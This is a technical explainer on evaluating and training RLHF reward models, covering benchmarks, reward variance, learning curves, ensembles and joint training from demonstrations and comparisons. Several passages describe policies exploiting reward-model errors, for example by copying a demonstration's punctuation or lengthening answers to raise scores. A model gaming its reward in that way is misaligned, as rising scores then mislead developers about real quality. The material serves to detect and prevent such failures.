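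Label noise had a similar effect. When the researchers drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, fewer than 3% were wrong and test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. In one experiment, adding more of this noisy data seemed to make the policy worse, though the share of wrong labels barely changed. This suggests that collecting more comparisons doesn't reliably make up for label noise when the data also contains misleading patterns.

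### What reward benchmarks measure

A developer who wants to use an existing reward model can look up its score on a public benchmark. The score is usually accuracy on held-out comparisons whose prompts and responses somebody else chose. *RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. These prompts test factual accuracy, following exact instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth set has prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. On that set, a good reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

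The benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. Its developers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per question, with questions from seven other tests. A model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its choices.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less well. *RewardBench 2* also used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, starting from an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, at about the level of a comparable DPO model, which averaged 60.3. But some of the top-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because they came from a different base model than the policy did. Training a reward model on different prompts from those in the PPO run also lowered the results. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends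 applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model and prompts.

Other evidence on benchmarks is also mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly better with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. This benchmark may help developers of personalised systems, but it doesn't remove the dependence on the policy that *RewardBench 2* found.

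### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. On-policy accuracy is the reward model's accuracy on these responses, and off-policy accuracy is its accuracy on a fixed dataset from other sources. A developer measures on-policy accuracy by sampling pairs of responses from the policy and asking people or a stronger model which is better.

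The two measures can rank reward models in opposite orders. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from their own 2.8-billion-parameter policy and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a strong reward model supplied the true rewards. The table shows three of the five trained models.

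| Share of training pairs from the policy | Off-policy accuracy | On-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |

Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. Someone who checked only off-policy accuracy would choose such a model, the one in the last row.

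The last column measures how widely the reward model separates the policy's outputs. For one prompt, the reward variance is

average over the policy's responses of (reward − average reward)²

Suppose the policy writes the polite email 20% of the time and the curt one 80% of the time. If their rewards differ by 1.5, the reward variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.5², or 0.36. If they differ by 0.01, the variance is only 0.000016, even though the reward model still ranks the emails correctly. The gradient that raises the odds of the polite email is 0.2 × 0.8 times the difference in reward, so it falls from 0.24 to 0.0016, and training starts out 150 times slower. Multiplying every reward by 150 would fix the slow start in this example, but it would also magnify any large mistakes elsewhere.

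Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. To test the effect, they squeezed the true reward's values together without changing any ranking, which produced a reward model with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11 (with all rewards put on a common scale). It improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

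After one epoch, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation for accuracy was −0.40, partly because the comparison included the artificially squeezed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. High variance alone isn't enough. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and didn't produce the best policies. Variance makes no difference to best-of-n, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

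Some ranking errors do little harm. If a reward model scores a bad answer above a mediocre one but scores both below the policy's average reward, training will usually make both rarer, so their order hardly matters. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) propose a "harm-aware" accuracy that ignores a ranking error if every worse answer scores below that average. They also prove that underrating a mediocre answer can speed up training, because a policy that often writes such an answer may otherwise settle on it and take a very long time to find a better one.

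Harm-aware accuracy was tested by training four policies, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Knowing which errors the policy is likely to exploit helps predict the gain, but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### A learning curve over dataset size

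To find out whether more comparisons would help, a developer can train the reward model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data, and test each version on the same held-out and on-policy pairs. If accuracy is still rising between half and all of the data, more data will probably improve it further. If accuracy has levelled off, the model may be close to the limit set by human disagreement, or the added comparisons may only repeat what the earlier ones contained.

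With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues did little better than chance, whatever their size. With more comparisons they all improved, the larger ones generally faster. Training for four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while one epoch on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The threshold of 2,000 probably depends on the models and the method, since Tao and colleagues obtained a useful reward by starting from 1,000 comparisons and features from a newer language model.

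Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured a longer curve with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach. It closely followed

peak gain = a + b · √(log M)

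where a and b are constants. Under this formula, the first 5,400 additional comparisons, from 600 to 6,000, add 0.42b. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 takes 270,000 more comparisons and adds only 0.34b. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well, but it also implies steeply diminishing returns. The pattern held even when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

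The theory behind this curve also suggests how far to optimise against the reward model. In a simplified model with independent, normally distributed rewards, the gain can't exceed a constant times √min(K, log(1 + 2pM)), where K is the KL divergence from the original policy and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the original policy can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, roughly the effect of choosing among ten times as many responses. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies or use human labels. They also increased M by adding prompts, so the curve may look different for a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

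Test accuracy can also rise with more data while the policy gets worse. When Tien and colleagues increased the Reacher data from 7,140 to 52,326 comparisons, test accuracy rose from 96.2% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward fell from −12 to −43. In the feeding task, accuracy also rose as the dataset grew, but the policy improved, with its success rate rising from 6% to 44% and then 60%.

### Disagreement between retrained copies

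To check whether the comparisons leave the reward undetermined, a developer can train a few copies of the reward model and have each one rank the same pairs of on-policy responses. Rankings are easier to compare than raw scores because each copy has its own zero point and scale. Pairs on which the copies disagree are good candidates for new human labels. The developer can also use the copies as an ensemble and train the policy on their combined score.

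The copies need to differ in more than the order of their training data. In the earlier example with quality and length, copies that start with both weights at zero agree perfectly, and all misjudge the worse, longer answer. Copies that start from different weights or learn from different prompts are more likely to expose the problem. Copies of the same pretrained language model share most of their initial weights, so their mistakes may still be similar.

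Two copies of a reward model can agree on many pairs that both rank incorrectly. Suppose each copy ranks 70% of pairs correctly and the two disagree on 10%. Exactly one copy is wrong on each pair where they disagree, so each is wrong on 5% of all pairs there. Each copy is wrong on 30% of pairs in total, so both must be wrong on another 25%, where they agree. Disagreement therefore reveals only one sixth of each copy's errors. Although it is good evidence that something is wrong, agreement is only weak evidence that the reward model is right.

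### A short training run with an independent judge

A reward model needs good accuracy, because optimising an inaccurate reward can easily make the policy worse, but good accuracy doesn't guarantee that the policy will improve. *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with comparable scores on several benchmarks to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model in separate runs. One policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other's performance collapsed. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, so an independent measure of quality was needed to distinguish them.

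The developer does a short training run on a sample of prompts, saves the policy at regular intervals and has a judge compare its answers with the original policy's. The judge can be a panel of people or a stronger model, preferably from a different family and with different training data. If the reward keeps rising while the judge's ratings fall, the reward model has failed, or the policy has changed too much for the reward model to score its answers reliably. It also helps to record the length of the answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise scores by making the policy's answers longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model also produced the better policy.

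Best-of-n is an easier first step because it needs no training. Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. But a good best-of-n result doesn't rule out the failures that *RewardBench 2* found when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, so it can't replace the training run.

A short run can still mislead, because it may end before the decline begins and it favours reward models that produce early gains. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, training on some learned rewards worked better at first than training on the true reward, but the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse later. The test run should therefore reach at least the KL divergence from the original policy that the developer plans to reach in the full run. A judge that shares the reward model's bias toward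 long or confident answers will also miss the problem, so people should check a sample of its verdicts.

If the judge's ratings fall late in the run, the developer can stop earlier or collect new comparisons and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of refitting. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is

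R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Four stages would add about 1.4βd compared with one. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, and the researchers expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. Refitting doesn't reduce the loss from noise, which is part of α. Joint training also refits the reward model repeatedly, but it contrasts the policy's new responses with existing demonstrations instead of collecting new comparisons, so this formula can't be used to estimate the size of its benefit.

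## How to train the reward model and the policy together

A demonstration records what an expert wrote but not what the expert rejected, so learning a reward from it requires an assumption about how experts choose, just as learning from comparisons relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning assumes that experts act like the policy that maximizes some unknown reward minus the KL penalty. It then searches for the reward whose best policy is most likely to produce the demonstrations.

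### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

For a single response, the best policy for a reward r has the form given earlier:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The log-probability of a demonstrated response y_E is therefore

log π_r(y_E | x) = log π_ref(y_E | x) + r(x, y_E) / β − log Z(x)

Training adjusts the reward model to raise the average of this quantity over the demonstrations. The first term doesn't depend on the reward, and the second rises with the reward of the demonstrated response. Nobody can compute the third for real text, but its gradient is simple. Differentiating log Z(x) gives the gradient of each response's reward, divided by β and weighted by that response's probability under π_r. The whole gradient is then

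(1/β) · [∇r(x, y_E) − average of ∇r(x, y′) over responses y′ from π_r]

Sampling from the policy gives an estimate of the average, so each update needs only a demonstration and one of the policy's own responses to the same prompt. The update raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the policy's response.

In the earlier example of the two emails, suppose the initial model writes the polite reply 20% of the time, β is 1, and the reward model stores a separate number for each reply, starting at zero. An expert demonstrates the polite reply. The gradient is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the polite reply and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for the curt one. With a step size of 0.5, the rewards become 0.4 and −0.4, and the best policy for the new reward writes the polite reply 36% of the time. A second update raises this to 51%.

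If 90% of experts write the polite reply, the updates settle, on average, when the policy also writes it 90% of the time. The polite reply then leads by 3.6 points. If every expert writes it, the lead keeps growing at a slowing rate, much as it does when a reward model ranks all of its comparisons correctly.

The learned reward also depends on the initial model. If that model already wrote the polite reply 90% of the time, the lead would be zero, because the policy would match the experts without any reward. Developers usually fit the initial model to the same demonstrations that they later use to train the reward model. If SFT matched the experts perfectly, the reward model could learn nothing from those demonstrations, so the method relies on the remaining differences between the SFT model's replies and the experts' replies.

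A fully flexible reward would lead to the same policy that SFT aims for, one that produces responses as often as they appear in the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues expect joint training to generalise better because a learned reward can score responses that no expert wrote. The policy also trains on its own outputs, which matters in long tasks, where one mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Sun and van der Schaar cite a classical bound under which the number of mistakes in behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. At a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, compared with one if the expert also labels the states that the policy reaches. However, Zeng and colleagues cite newer theory in which behaviour cloning does not get worse with length, provided that training minimises its loss exactly.

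The same gradient works for a robot, whose actions affect later states. The log-probability of each action depends on the long-run value of taking it minus the value of the current state. When we add these up along a trajectory, the values of successive states cancel, leaving the trajectory's total reward minus the value of the starting state. The update therefore raises the total reward of the expert's trajectory and lowers the total reward of the policy's trajectory. Suppose the reward has a single weight, which applies at each step when the robot is upright. If the expert is upright for 900 of 1,000 steps and the policy for 300, the gradient for that weight is proportional to the difference, 600 (ignoring any discount on later rewards).

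Maximum-likelihood IRL predates its use in language models. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes a version that fits the reward as a weighted sum of known features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses a neural network instead and trains it on the difference between how often the expert and the learner visit each state.

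### The joint objective

AIHF adds the likelihood of the comparisons to that of the demonstrations:

maximise w1 · L1(π_r) + L2(r) over rewards r, where π_r maximises E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

L1 is the average log-probability of the demonstrations under the policy, and L2 is the average log-probability of the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The demonstration weight w1 sets how much L1 counts relative to L2. Only the reward has to be chosen, because each reward determines the best policy for it.

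Joint training in AIHF is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The idea comes from economics, where a leader moves first and a follower responds in its own interest. For example, a city might set a road toll knowing that drivers will then choose their cheapest routes, so it has to judge the toll by the traffic that results. In AIHF, the outer problem is to choose a reward, and the inner problem is to find the policy that maximises it. The outer objective depends partly on how well that policy reproduces the demonstrations.

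*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) solves a small bilevel problem exactly. In its simplest form, a model predicts a number with a bell curve, and the data has variance σ². The outer problem is to find the penalty U on squared error that makes the data as likely as possible. The inner problem is to balance this penalty against a bonus λ for keeping the predictions spread out, and the best variance for the predictions is λ/(2U). The data is most likely when this variance equals σ², so the best penalty is λ/(2σ²), which is smaller for noisier data. If λ is 1 and the data has a variance of 4, the best U is 0.125. A penalty of 0.5 would produce a variance of 1 and an overconfident model.

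Most bilevel problems have no such formula, so the usual methods differentiate through every step of the inner training or solve a large system of equations involving second derivatives. Both require a lot of computation for large networks. AIHF avoids this because the formula for the best policy reduces the gradient of L1 to a difference between two rewards.

L1 and L2 don't automatically put rewards on the same scale. Li and colleagues derive both from a model of choice in which rewards are divided by β, but they leave β out of the comparison loss. Suppose β is 0.1, the initial model writes both emails equally often, and 90% of people favour the polite one. Comparisons then imply that the polite email's reward is higher by log 9, or 2.2 points, while demonstrations imply a difference of only 0.22. In effect, the objective treats the expert's choices as ten times as sensitive to differences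 in reward as the rater's. Dividing the reward difference by β in the comparison loss would remove the discrepancy.

### The training loop

AIHF alternates between the two problems:

1. Train the policy against the current reward for a while, with the KL penalty.
2. Draw a demonstration and sample the policy's own response to the same prompt.
3. Draw a comparison from the preference dataset.
4. Compute the combined gradient and update the reward model.
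5. Return to step 1.

The combined gradient is

w1 · [∇r(demonstration) − ∇r(policy's response)] + [1 − σ(r(preferred) − r(other))] · [∇r(preferred) − ∇r(other)]

The table works through one update with w1 at 0.1 and a step size of 1, again storing a separate reward for each response.

| Response | Reward before | Change | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.0 | +0.10 | 1.10 |
| Policy's response | 1.5 | −0.10 | 1.40 |
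| Preferred response in the comparison | 0.5 | +0.62 | 1.12 |
| Other response in the comparison | 1.0 | −0.62 | 0.38 |

The reward model now ranks the comparison correctly, but it still scores the policy's response above the demonstration. If we repeat the update, the change from the comparison shrinks as the preferred response moves ahead, and falls below 0.1 once the lead passes 2.2 points. The change from the demonstration stays at 0.1 however far ahead the demonstration gets, and cancels out only when the policy starts to write responses like the demonstrations. If the policy can't, perhaps because the KL penalty is too strong, the demonstration gains 0.2 points on the policy's response with every update.

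Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend applying the same function to the demonstration term as to the comparisons. The updates to the reward model then shrink as the demonstration's reward rises above that of the policy's latest response. This amounts to a Bradley-Terry loss in which the demonstration is always preferred to that response.

The replacement is more stable, but it also changes where training ends up. With demonstrations alone and a fully flexible reward, the original update stops only when the policy matches the experts. In the Bradley-Terry version, the reward settles at the logarithm of how much likelier a response is from an expert than from the current policy. If the policy matched the experts, this reward would be the same for every response, and the KL penalty would move the policy back towards the initial model. Training therefore ends with a policy between the initial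 model and the experts. For example, if the initial model writes the polite email 20% of the time and experts write it 90% of the time, the policy ends at 60% when β is 1 and at 87% when β is 0.1. In this example, a small β brings the policy close to the experts.

Computing the exact gradient requires samples from the best policy for the current reward, which would mean finishing reinforcement learning before each reward update. AIHF samples from the partly trained policy instead. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) introduced this shortcut for demonstrations alone, improving the policy once between reward updates. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) compares the shortcut to actor-critic methods, which also update two networks in turn without fully training either one first. The same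 paper acknowledges that the resulting gradient can be a very coarse approximation, though Li and colleagues prove that AIHF converges under certain assumptions.

### Simpler versions of the method

Setting w1 to zero recovers the staged pipeline. The reward then depends only on the comparisons, so a developer can fit it once and then train the policy. Alternating between reward and policy updates would change nothing, because the comparisons are fixed and don't depend on the policy. In AIHF, the policy affects the reward only through the demonstration term, so the reward model can learn to penalise a new bad behaviour only because that behaviour differs from the demonstrations.

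Direct AIHF removes the requirement that the policy be optimal for an explicit reward. As in DPO, it writes the reward in terms of the policy, and it trains the policy to maximise

w1 · log π(y_E | x) + log σ(β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

averaged over the data, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. The first term is ordinary SFT and the second is DPO. Zeng and colleagues identify this with Regularized Preference Optimization, a method that Zhihan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024.

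The SFT term can fix a known fault in DPO. Suppose the initial model writes the polite and curt emails equally often and never writes a third, nonsensical one, and the only comparison favours the polite email. Any policy that sometimes writes the polite email and never writes the curt one minimises the DPO loss, even if 99% of its replies are nonsense. If the polite email is also a demonstration, the combined loss is lowest only when the policy writes it every time. The SFT term protects much less on prompts unlike any in the demonstrations.

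Self-play AIHF also has no separate reward model, but it replaces the SFT term with a DPO loss that treats the demonstration as preferred over a response from the current policy. It resembles SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training on demonstrations alone. SPIN uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, whereas self-play AIHF uses the initial model throughout.

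| Version | Role of the demonstrations | Separate reward model | Sampling from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = 0 (staged) | Training the SFT model | Yes | For the policy's updates |
| Direct AIHF | SFT term in the policy's loss | No | None |
| Self-play AIHF | Winners over the policy's responses | No | For the policy's updates |
| Full AIHF | Term in the reward model's loss | Yes | For both models' updates |

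Direct AIHF is the easiest to add to an existing DPO setup, but it never trains on the current policy's outputs. It therefore can't correct new errors as the policy changes, which is the reason for running the full loop. A developer who wants an explicit reward model but can't alternate between reward and policy updates can still train the reward model once on the pooled demonstrations and preferences before reinforcement learning.

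### Choosing the settings

The demonstration weight w1 is hard to choose because the value that counts every record equally can be far from the values used in practice. L1 and L2 are averages, so counting every record equally means setting w1 to the number of demonstrations divided by the number of comparisons. In the largest experiment by Li and colleagues, with 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons, that would be 3.4. They tested Direct AIHF in this setting with weights between 0.0001 and 0.01, and the average benchmark score varied by less than one percentage point across those weights.

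The length of the responses helps explain such small weights. The SFT term sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a demonstration. A 300-token response with an average log-probability of −1 has a loss of 300, while a comparison has a loss of 0.69 if the model scores both responses equally. A weight of 0.001 reduces the loss of 300 to 0.3. Full AIHF uses a difference between two rewards instead of a sum over tokens, so a weight that works for Direct AIHF may be far too small for it. β also matters, because the reward update that Li and colleagues give leaves out the factor 1/β. With β at 0.1, a weight of 0.01 in their update corresponds to 0.001 in the original objective.

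A developer can reasonably start by measuring the sizes of the two gradients on a few batches and choosing a w1 that makes the sizes similar. The developer can then try values several times larger and smaller, and compare the resulting reward models on held-out human comparisons of the policy's own outputs.

The amount of policy training between reward updates is also a compromise. With too little, the policy's responses still reflect older rewards, and the reward model keeps penalising behaviour that the policy is already losing. With too much, the policy can exploit errors in the current reward before the next update corrects them, which wastes computation. For their simulated robots, Li and colleagues trained the policy in each round for 5,000 steps of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. A developer working with language models can limit each round by its KL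 divergence instead, since the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and batch size.

Initialisation affects both training speed and what the reward model can learn. Language models normally start from SFT, because a reward model can too easily tell gibberish from demonstrations. But the better the SFT model already imitates the demonstrations, the less they add to the reward. Reserving some demonstrations for the reward model would let it still learn some of what they contain. In the robot experiments, AIHF started from a random policy, while the staged pipeline started from behaviour cloning. The reward model can start from the SFT model's weights, or from an ordinary reward model already fitted to the comparisons. The second option makes early rounds less erratic, because the policy isn't trained on a nearly random reward.

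Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. PPO usually needs a critic, an additional network that predicts the reward from a partial response. Zeng and colleagues cite an argument that language models don't need PPO's safeguards against unstable updates, because their gradients are less noisy than those in other reinforcement learning problems. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, needs no critic. Its variant RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others.

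For their 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues used online DPO. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a new pair for DPO. This is easier to run than PPO, but it doesn't use the size of the gap between the two scores or any of the responses in between. Their largest test of AIHF therefore used a different policy optimiser from a standard PPO pipeline.

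### Memory and generation costs

Li and colleagues used online DPO because their eight GPUs, with 40 gigabytes of memory each, did not have enough memory to run AIHF with PPO at this size. Training with the Adam optimiser commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. A frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 gigabytes. The estimates below assume that all networks are the same size and stay in memory.

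| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged pipeline with PPO | Policy, critic | Reward model, reference | 252 GB |
| AIHF with PPO | Policy, critic, reward model | Reference | 350 GB |
| AIHF with online DPO | Policy, reward model | Reference | 238 GB |
| Direct AIHF | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |

The eight processors have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, and training also needs memory for intermediate results. AIHF with PPO needs an extra 98 gigabytes because it trains the reward model instead of freezing it. The reward model and policy updates alternate, so a developer can move the reward model's optimiser data to main memory while the policy trains, though this takes extra time. A smaller reward model also saves memory but may be less accurate.

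Generating text often takes the larger share of the compute. In self-play AIHF, Li and colleagues generated responses to 50,000 prompts in each epoch, with a limit of 512 tokens per sequence, or at most about 26 million tokens per epoch. An online method that generated four responses to each prompt in each of ten rounds could produce about a billion. The staged pipeline also generates text during reinforcement learning, so the compute that joint training adds comes mainly from the extra rounds the policy needs to adapt to a changing reward. The reward update can reuse responses that the policy has just generated for its own training, as long as the prompts have demonstrations.

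With robots, each round of training requires interaction with the environment. At 5,000 steps per round, 200 reward updates take a million steps. A simulator can run these quickly, but a physical machine could take hours or days.

### Signs that joint training is failing

A reward model trained to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses may learn to recognise where a text came from instead of how good it is. Sun and van der Schaar describe a closely related method in which a classifier, called a discriminator, estimates the probability D that a response is a demonstration. The reward is log D − log(1 − D). If a harmless punctuation habit in a demonstration raises D to 0.999, the demonstration gets a reward of 6.9, even when the policy's answer is just as helpful. The policy can then raise its reward by copying the punctuation.

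The demonstrations for the 7-billion-parameter experiment came from UltraChat, a set of conversations generated by a commercial language model. A reward model trained on them could learn to favour that language model's style.

A reward model can learn to recognise where a response came from instead of judging its quality. The clearest warning is that it separates demonstrations from policy responses almost perfectly while its accuracy on held-out human comparisons stays flat or falls. A developer can also test it by editing the demonstrations. Their rewards should barely change when a language model rewords them without changing their content, but should drop when someone adds a factual error and keeps the style. If the opposite happens, the reward model has learned to recognise the source. Remedies include lowering w1, removing obvious formatting differences and collecting comparisons between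 demonstrations and good policy responses.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations by giving the discriminator only a small set of features of each response. PARED improved both a base model and a model that had already gone through SFT. Restricting the features makes the reward easier to inspect and rules out many accidental cues. However, the reward can't account for any quality that the chosen features leave out, and a feature such as length could still skew it.

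A widening gap between the rewards of the demonstrations and the policy's responses is another bad sign, particularly if independent ratings of the policy aren't improving. The policy may be unable to imitate the demonstrations, or the reward may be growing without limit. A shrinking gap is more ambiguous. It can mean that the policy now writes as well as the experts, but with the Bradley-Terry version of the demonstration term, it also means that this term provides little further training signal for the reward model. The final reward model may then be less useful than an earlier one for other purposes, such as best-of-n sampling. Developers who plan to reuse it should save several versions and test each one.

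Treating every demonstration as better than the policy's response becomes a problem once the policy surpasses its demonstrators, as in the earlier work by Ibarz and colleagues. Developers can detect this by asking people to compare the policy's recent responses with the demonstrations. If people often prefer the policy's responses, the developer should reduce w1 or replace the weaker demonstrations.

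Repeated training on self-generated responses can fail abruptly. Zeng and colleagues ran two rounds of SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions scored out of 10. The score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round, then fell to 3.29 in the second. Their IRL method, which trained a separate reward model, reached 6.33 and then 6.60. This is only one experiment, but it shows why a developer should evaluate the policy after every round and keep earlier versions.

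## A worked comparison of staged and joint estimates

Joint training needs more memory than a staged pipeline and has its own failure modes, so a developer needs a reason to expect a better policy from it. In *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, the June 2024 version of the AIHF paper, Li, Zeng and colleagues give one that a reader can check by hand. They work out which policy each method would reach from the same data if every optimisation ran to completion, so any difference comes from how the methods combine demonstrations and comparisons.

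### Two equally good answers

Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and that people like them equally. A developer has 100 demonstrations, 50 of each answer, and 10 comparisons, six of which A wins. This split is very weak evidence that people prefer A, since ten tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven 75% of the time.

In the staged pipeline, the SFT policy matches the demonstrations and writes A 50% of the time. The reward model is trained only on the comparisons and gives A a lead of log(6/4), or 0.41 points. With a KL coefficient β of 1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of A by 6/4, so the final policy writes A 60% of the time. Joint training fits a single reward to all 110 records. A was chosen in 56 of them, so the policy writes A 56/110, or 51%, of the time.

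Swapping the datasets doesn't change either figure. If 10 demonstrations split 6 to 4 in favor of A and 100 comparisons split evenly, the policy produces A 60% of the time after SFT. The reward model gives both answers the same score, so reinforcement learning doesn't change the policy.

| Demonstrations (A/B) | Comparisons won (A/B) | Staged policy writes A | Joint policy writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
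| 50/50 | 6/4 | 60% | 51% |
| 6/4 | 50/50 | 60% | 51% |

The joint figures depend on two assumptions that matter a lot in practice: every record has equal weight, and the reference policy in the KL penalty gives both answers equal probability.

### Adding two estimates or averaging them

Let p_D be the share of demonstrations that show A, and p_P the share of comparisons that A wins. SFT sets the reference policy's odds of A to p_D / (1 − p_D), and the reward model's lead for A is log(p_P / (1 − p_P)). Putting both into the formula for the best policy gives

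staged log-odds of A = log(p_D / (1 − p_D)) + (1/β) · log(p_P / (1 − p_P))

Each term is an estimate of how much better A is than B, and the staged pipeline adds them. The same holds for any number of answers. Li and colleagues show that the staged policy is the softmax of the sum of two rewards, one estimated from each dataset. (A softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total.)

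In joint training with β at 1 and an even reference, the probability that the policy writes A equals the probability that A wins a comparison. Calling both p, the log-likelihood of the 110 records is

56 · log p + 54 · log(1 − p)

This is highest when 56/p = 54/(1 − p), so p is 56/110. With D demonstrations and P comparisons, the general result is

joint p = (D · p_D + P · p_P) / (D + P)

which is an average weighted by the size of each dataset.

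The joint estimate is less noisy than the staged one because it averages the two datasets, whereas the staged policy adds an estimate from each. If the records are independent and both datasets reflect the same true share p, the variance of the joint estimate is p(1 − p)/(D + P). For 110 records and a true share of 50%, the standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points. The staged policy's variance is roughly p(1 − p) · (1/D + 1/P), which gives a standard deviation of about 17 points. Most of that comes from the ten comparisons, and the hundred demonstrations don't reduce it. Even if the two datasets were the same size, the staged policy would have four times the variance, because a sum of two numbers is twice their average. Zeng and colleagues cite these examples as a reason to expect joint training to work better with unequal amounts of data. Li and colleagues also tested this on language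 models.

This calculation doesn't require alternating updates, because a single count of the 110 records is enough. The example therefore supports pooling the data, but it can't show how well alternating updates work on real text, where AIHF has to rely on sampling.

### What the KL coefficient and the demonstration weight can fix

A developer who suspects that ten comparisons are unreliable can raise the KL penalty. With β at 10 instead of 1, dividing A's lead of 0.41 by β leaves only 0.04, and the staged policy writes A 51% of the time. The staged pipeline then matches joint training without any change to the reward model. This option doesn't appear in Li and colleagues' derivation because they use the same β in the comparison loss and the KL penalty. Raising both to 10 makes the fitted reward ten times larger, which cancels the stronger penalty, so the developer has to raise β in the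 penalty alone.

No value of β helps when the ten demonstrations are the unreliable part of the data. The reward model correctly gives A and B the same reward, and a difference of zero divided by any β is still zero, so the policy stays at SFT's 60%. β changes only how much the comparisons count. To reduce the demonstrations' influence, the developer would have to weaken SFT itself, perhaps by stopping it early.

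However, joint training may not fix this case either. If the reference in its KL penalty is an SFT model that already matches the same ten demonstrations, the demonstrations add nothing to the reward. The comparisons also don't distinguish A from B, so the policy stays at 60%, the staged result. Zeng and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry loss follows from AIHF's model of expert choice only when the reference is uniform, and a language model fine-tuned on demonstrations is far from uniform.

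Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, removed the reference by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the best policy depends only on the reward. In the two-answer example, their method would write A 50% of the time with a hundred evenly split comparisons, but 60% with ten comparisons split 6 to 4, because it ignores how often each demonstration occurs. On OPT-1.3B, a small language model, it also produced unnatural text. Perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. Their revised method drops the reference only for responses it classifies as plausible, and keeps the reference to penalise the rest.

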